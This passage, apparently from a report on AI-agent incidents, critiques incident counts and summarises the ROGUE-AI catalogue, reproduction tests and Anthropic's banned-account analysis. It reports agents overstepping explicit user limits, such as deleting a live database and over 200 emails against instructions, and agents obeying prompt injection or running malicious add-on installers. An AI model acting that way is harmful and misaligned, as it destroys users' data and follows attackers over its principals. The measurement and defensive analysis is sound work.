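Counts of attempts don't show how many people came to harm, so other researchers have counted reported incidents instead. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, all disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them, a system based on generative AI took some action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The rest had no recorded harm, so the size of such a catalogue is a poor guide to the number of victims.

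Wang and colleagues, who also replicated part of the Hugging Face attack, checked their reports more thoroughly than most. For their ROGUE-AI project, AI agents searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 253. Other agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation. They verified 244 incidents, 168 as written and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One headline, for example, blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

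The researchers then kept an incident only if the agent chose the action that caused the harm and they could reproduce the incident without training a model. They excluded failures of an AI company's own infrastructure and cases where the agent was doing what a malicious owner wanted. This left 199 eligible incidents: 89 demonstrations by researchers on shipped products, 72 cases of harm in the wild, 28 from AI companies' own tests and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports.

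The demonstrations and the real harm had very different causes.

| | Demonstrations on shipped products | Harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 89 | 72 |
| With an attacker | 88 (99%) | 10 (14%) |
| Without an attacker | 1 (1%) | 62 (86%) |
| Prompt injection | 76 (85%) | 2 (3%) |

Prompt injection made up 85% of the cases researchers demonstrated but less than 3% of the cases that caused real harm. In the typical harmful case, an agent made a mistake while doing its job. One assistant lost track of its user's instruction to only suggest deletions and deleted more than 200 of her emails. Another agent, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, transferred about $441,000 by mistake. Data loss was the most common kind of harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases.

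The contrast is too large for labelling errors to explain. Language models did the labelling, and when another model relabelled the 72 real incidents, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them. Even if the first labels had missed an attacker in all six disputed cases, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have had no attacker. Including the ten attack campaigns wouldn't remove the contrast either. If every one of them had been a prompt injection that did harm, injection would still account for only 12 of 82 cases (15%).

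Wang and colleagues left out agents with malicious owners, so their 86% share of real cases without an attacker applies only to agents working for their rightful users. Their catalogue excludes the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, the extortion that preceded it and Operation Snowball. Adding 53 real cases of misuse would have pushed the share without an attacker below half, so these figures don't show that attackers cause little of the harm done with AI.

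The catalogue also gives every incident the same weight, so one person's lost emails count as much as a break-in at a large company.

### How often current models repeat the harm

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline tests, each with synthetic data. In one case, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had told it to make no changes. The reported cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. The researchers recreated this setup so that running a routine software test would wipe the live records, and built a matched control in which the same test used a temporary database. Agents running current models deleted the live records in about half of the shared-database sessions and none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the reported cause.

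The team ran five models on every test, usually three times per version. The table shows the share of sessions that ended in harm for the models with the lowest and highest rates.

| Cause of the harm | Tests | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in content the agent read | 43 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 28% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Malicious or altered components | 13 | 49% (GPT-5.6-luna) | 73% (GPT-5.6-sol) |
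| No attacker | 48 | 20% (GPT-5.6-luna) | 31% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

In the controls for these tests, the rate was at most 1%.

Malicious add-ons did far more harm than planted text. An agent has some reason to distrust an order in a stranger's email, but the user has asked for the add-on, and following its setup steps is part of the job. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in all three sessions. Some add-ons, such as the postmark-mcp email server, do their damage as soon as the agent uses them, whatever the model decides. The high rates therefore result partly from how the add-ons work rather than from the model's judgement.

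The low rates for planted text should be read with some caution. In twelve tests that copied published attacks on real products, the five models did harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text had reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs, so the models often read it without carrying it out. But some tests lacked a detail the attack depended on, such as an interface that loads images automatically. When the researchers reran eight of the tests with such details restored, GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, did harm in five of them, and each of the newer models did so in at most four. Newer models seem to resist these attacks better, though not completely.

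All the rates also come from tests in which the agent had already encountered the trap, so they don't measure how often agents encounter traps in practice. The tests are grade 1.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Wang and colleagues excluded misuse, and Anthropic's records help to fill that gap. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match their activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

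Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 67% (560 accounts) used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had the highest average risk scores.

The analysis also found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The risk score adds the threat the user poses, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. An account can score highly without a known victim, so the rise doesn't measure confirmed harm.

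Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. It could raise the share of higher-risk attackers among those caught even if the attackers themselves didn't change. Suppose 100 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 50 low-risk and 25 higher-risk attackers in the first half, a third of those caught are higher-risk. If it catches 50 low-risk and 64 higher-risk attackers in the second half, the higher-risk share rises to 56%.

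Requests that suggest the user is already inside a network also became more common, which is some evidence of a real shift. But if Anthropic's detection looks for those requests, its data will overrepresent them too. The researchers also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they publish no totals for the two halves of the year, and a change in the mix can't show that the total grew.

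A sample of caught users can show that a kind of misuse exists and what those users asked for, but not what share of attackers use AI, because we don't know how many escaped detection or used another company's model. The 832 accounts may belong to fewer than 832 people, since one person can open several, and they aren't a count of victims.

### Where weak numbers come from

Some incident databases count demonstrations as harm. The OECD's AI-written database did this with Capsule Security's demonstration. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* does much the same with a test in which researchers showed that a planted document could make ChatGPT leak files from services such as Google Drive. The entry justifies this on the grounds that someone "could have" used the flaw maliciously, which it takes to indicate "realized harm or at least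 a concrete incident". Counting such entries as attacks mostly measures the amount of research being done.

Automatic summaries can also change figures. Microsoft found 50 requests from 31 companies, but OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to "over 50 companies". The summary also treats the harm as real because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

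Surveys cause a different problem when they combine confirmed and suspected incidents. The often-repeated figure that 88% of organisations have had a security incident involving AI agents includes both. It would be 88% whether 80 firms in 100 had confirmed an incident and 8 suspected one, or 8 had confirmed one and 80 suspected one. A suspicion might be based on just an odd log entry that nobody investigated. Survey answers also depend on what people count as an incident, which could range from a theft to an employee pasting a document into a chatbot.

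Totals for money lost to AI attacks are useful as evidence only if we can trace them to particular cases. Even a single loss can be hard to value. For the mistaken cryptocurrency transfer, Wang and colleagues cite two headlines with different amounts, $250,000 in CoinDesk and $442,000 in Cointelegraph. Readers can compare those figures because both refer to a known event. If a worldwide total comes without a list of cases, nobody can check which figure was used for a loss like this, whether the same loss was counted twice, or whether AI was involved in the crime at all.

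### Biases in both directions

Attacks look more common than they are, partly because security companies go looking for them and can easily list a harmless page as a threat. New kinds of attack also get more press than ordinary ones, so a theft carried out with an AI agent makes the news, while the same theft carried out with a stolen password and an old script may not.

Publicity also distorts comparisons between companies. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue and OpenAI's in 50, more than any other company's. Wang and colleagues think this probably reflects how many users these companies have and how openly people discuss their products. The two totals also include incidents from the companies' own tests, so a company that discloses its failures looks worse than one that does not.

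Other biases cause attacks to be undercounted. A person will probably notice missing files the same day, but may never find out that an attacker has copied files. This probably explains part of why the catalogue has 32 cases of data loss in the wild and only 10 of data disclosure. A company that discovers a theft may not know that an AI system was involved, or may prefer not to publish the details. Web scans also miss private messages and company documents, where an attacker would plant text for a particular victim.

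For prompt injection, unreported cases are the bigger worry. Researchers publish their demonstrations, but a thief whose attack works has good reason to keep it secret, so the two known cases of harm are a minimum. We don't know how many more there are, and it would be wrong to use the number of planted pages as an estimate.

None of these sources shows the risk per task either, because none records how much work agents do. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. If people gave agents about six times as much work in those ten months as in all of 2025, the risk per task of an incident without an attacker may not have changed.
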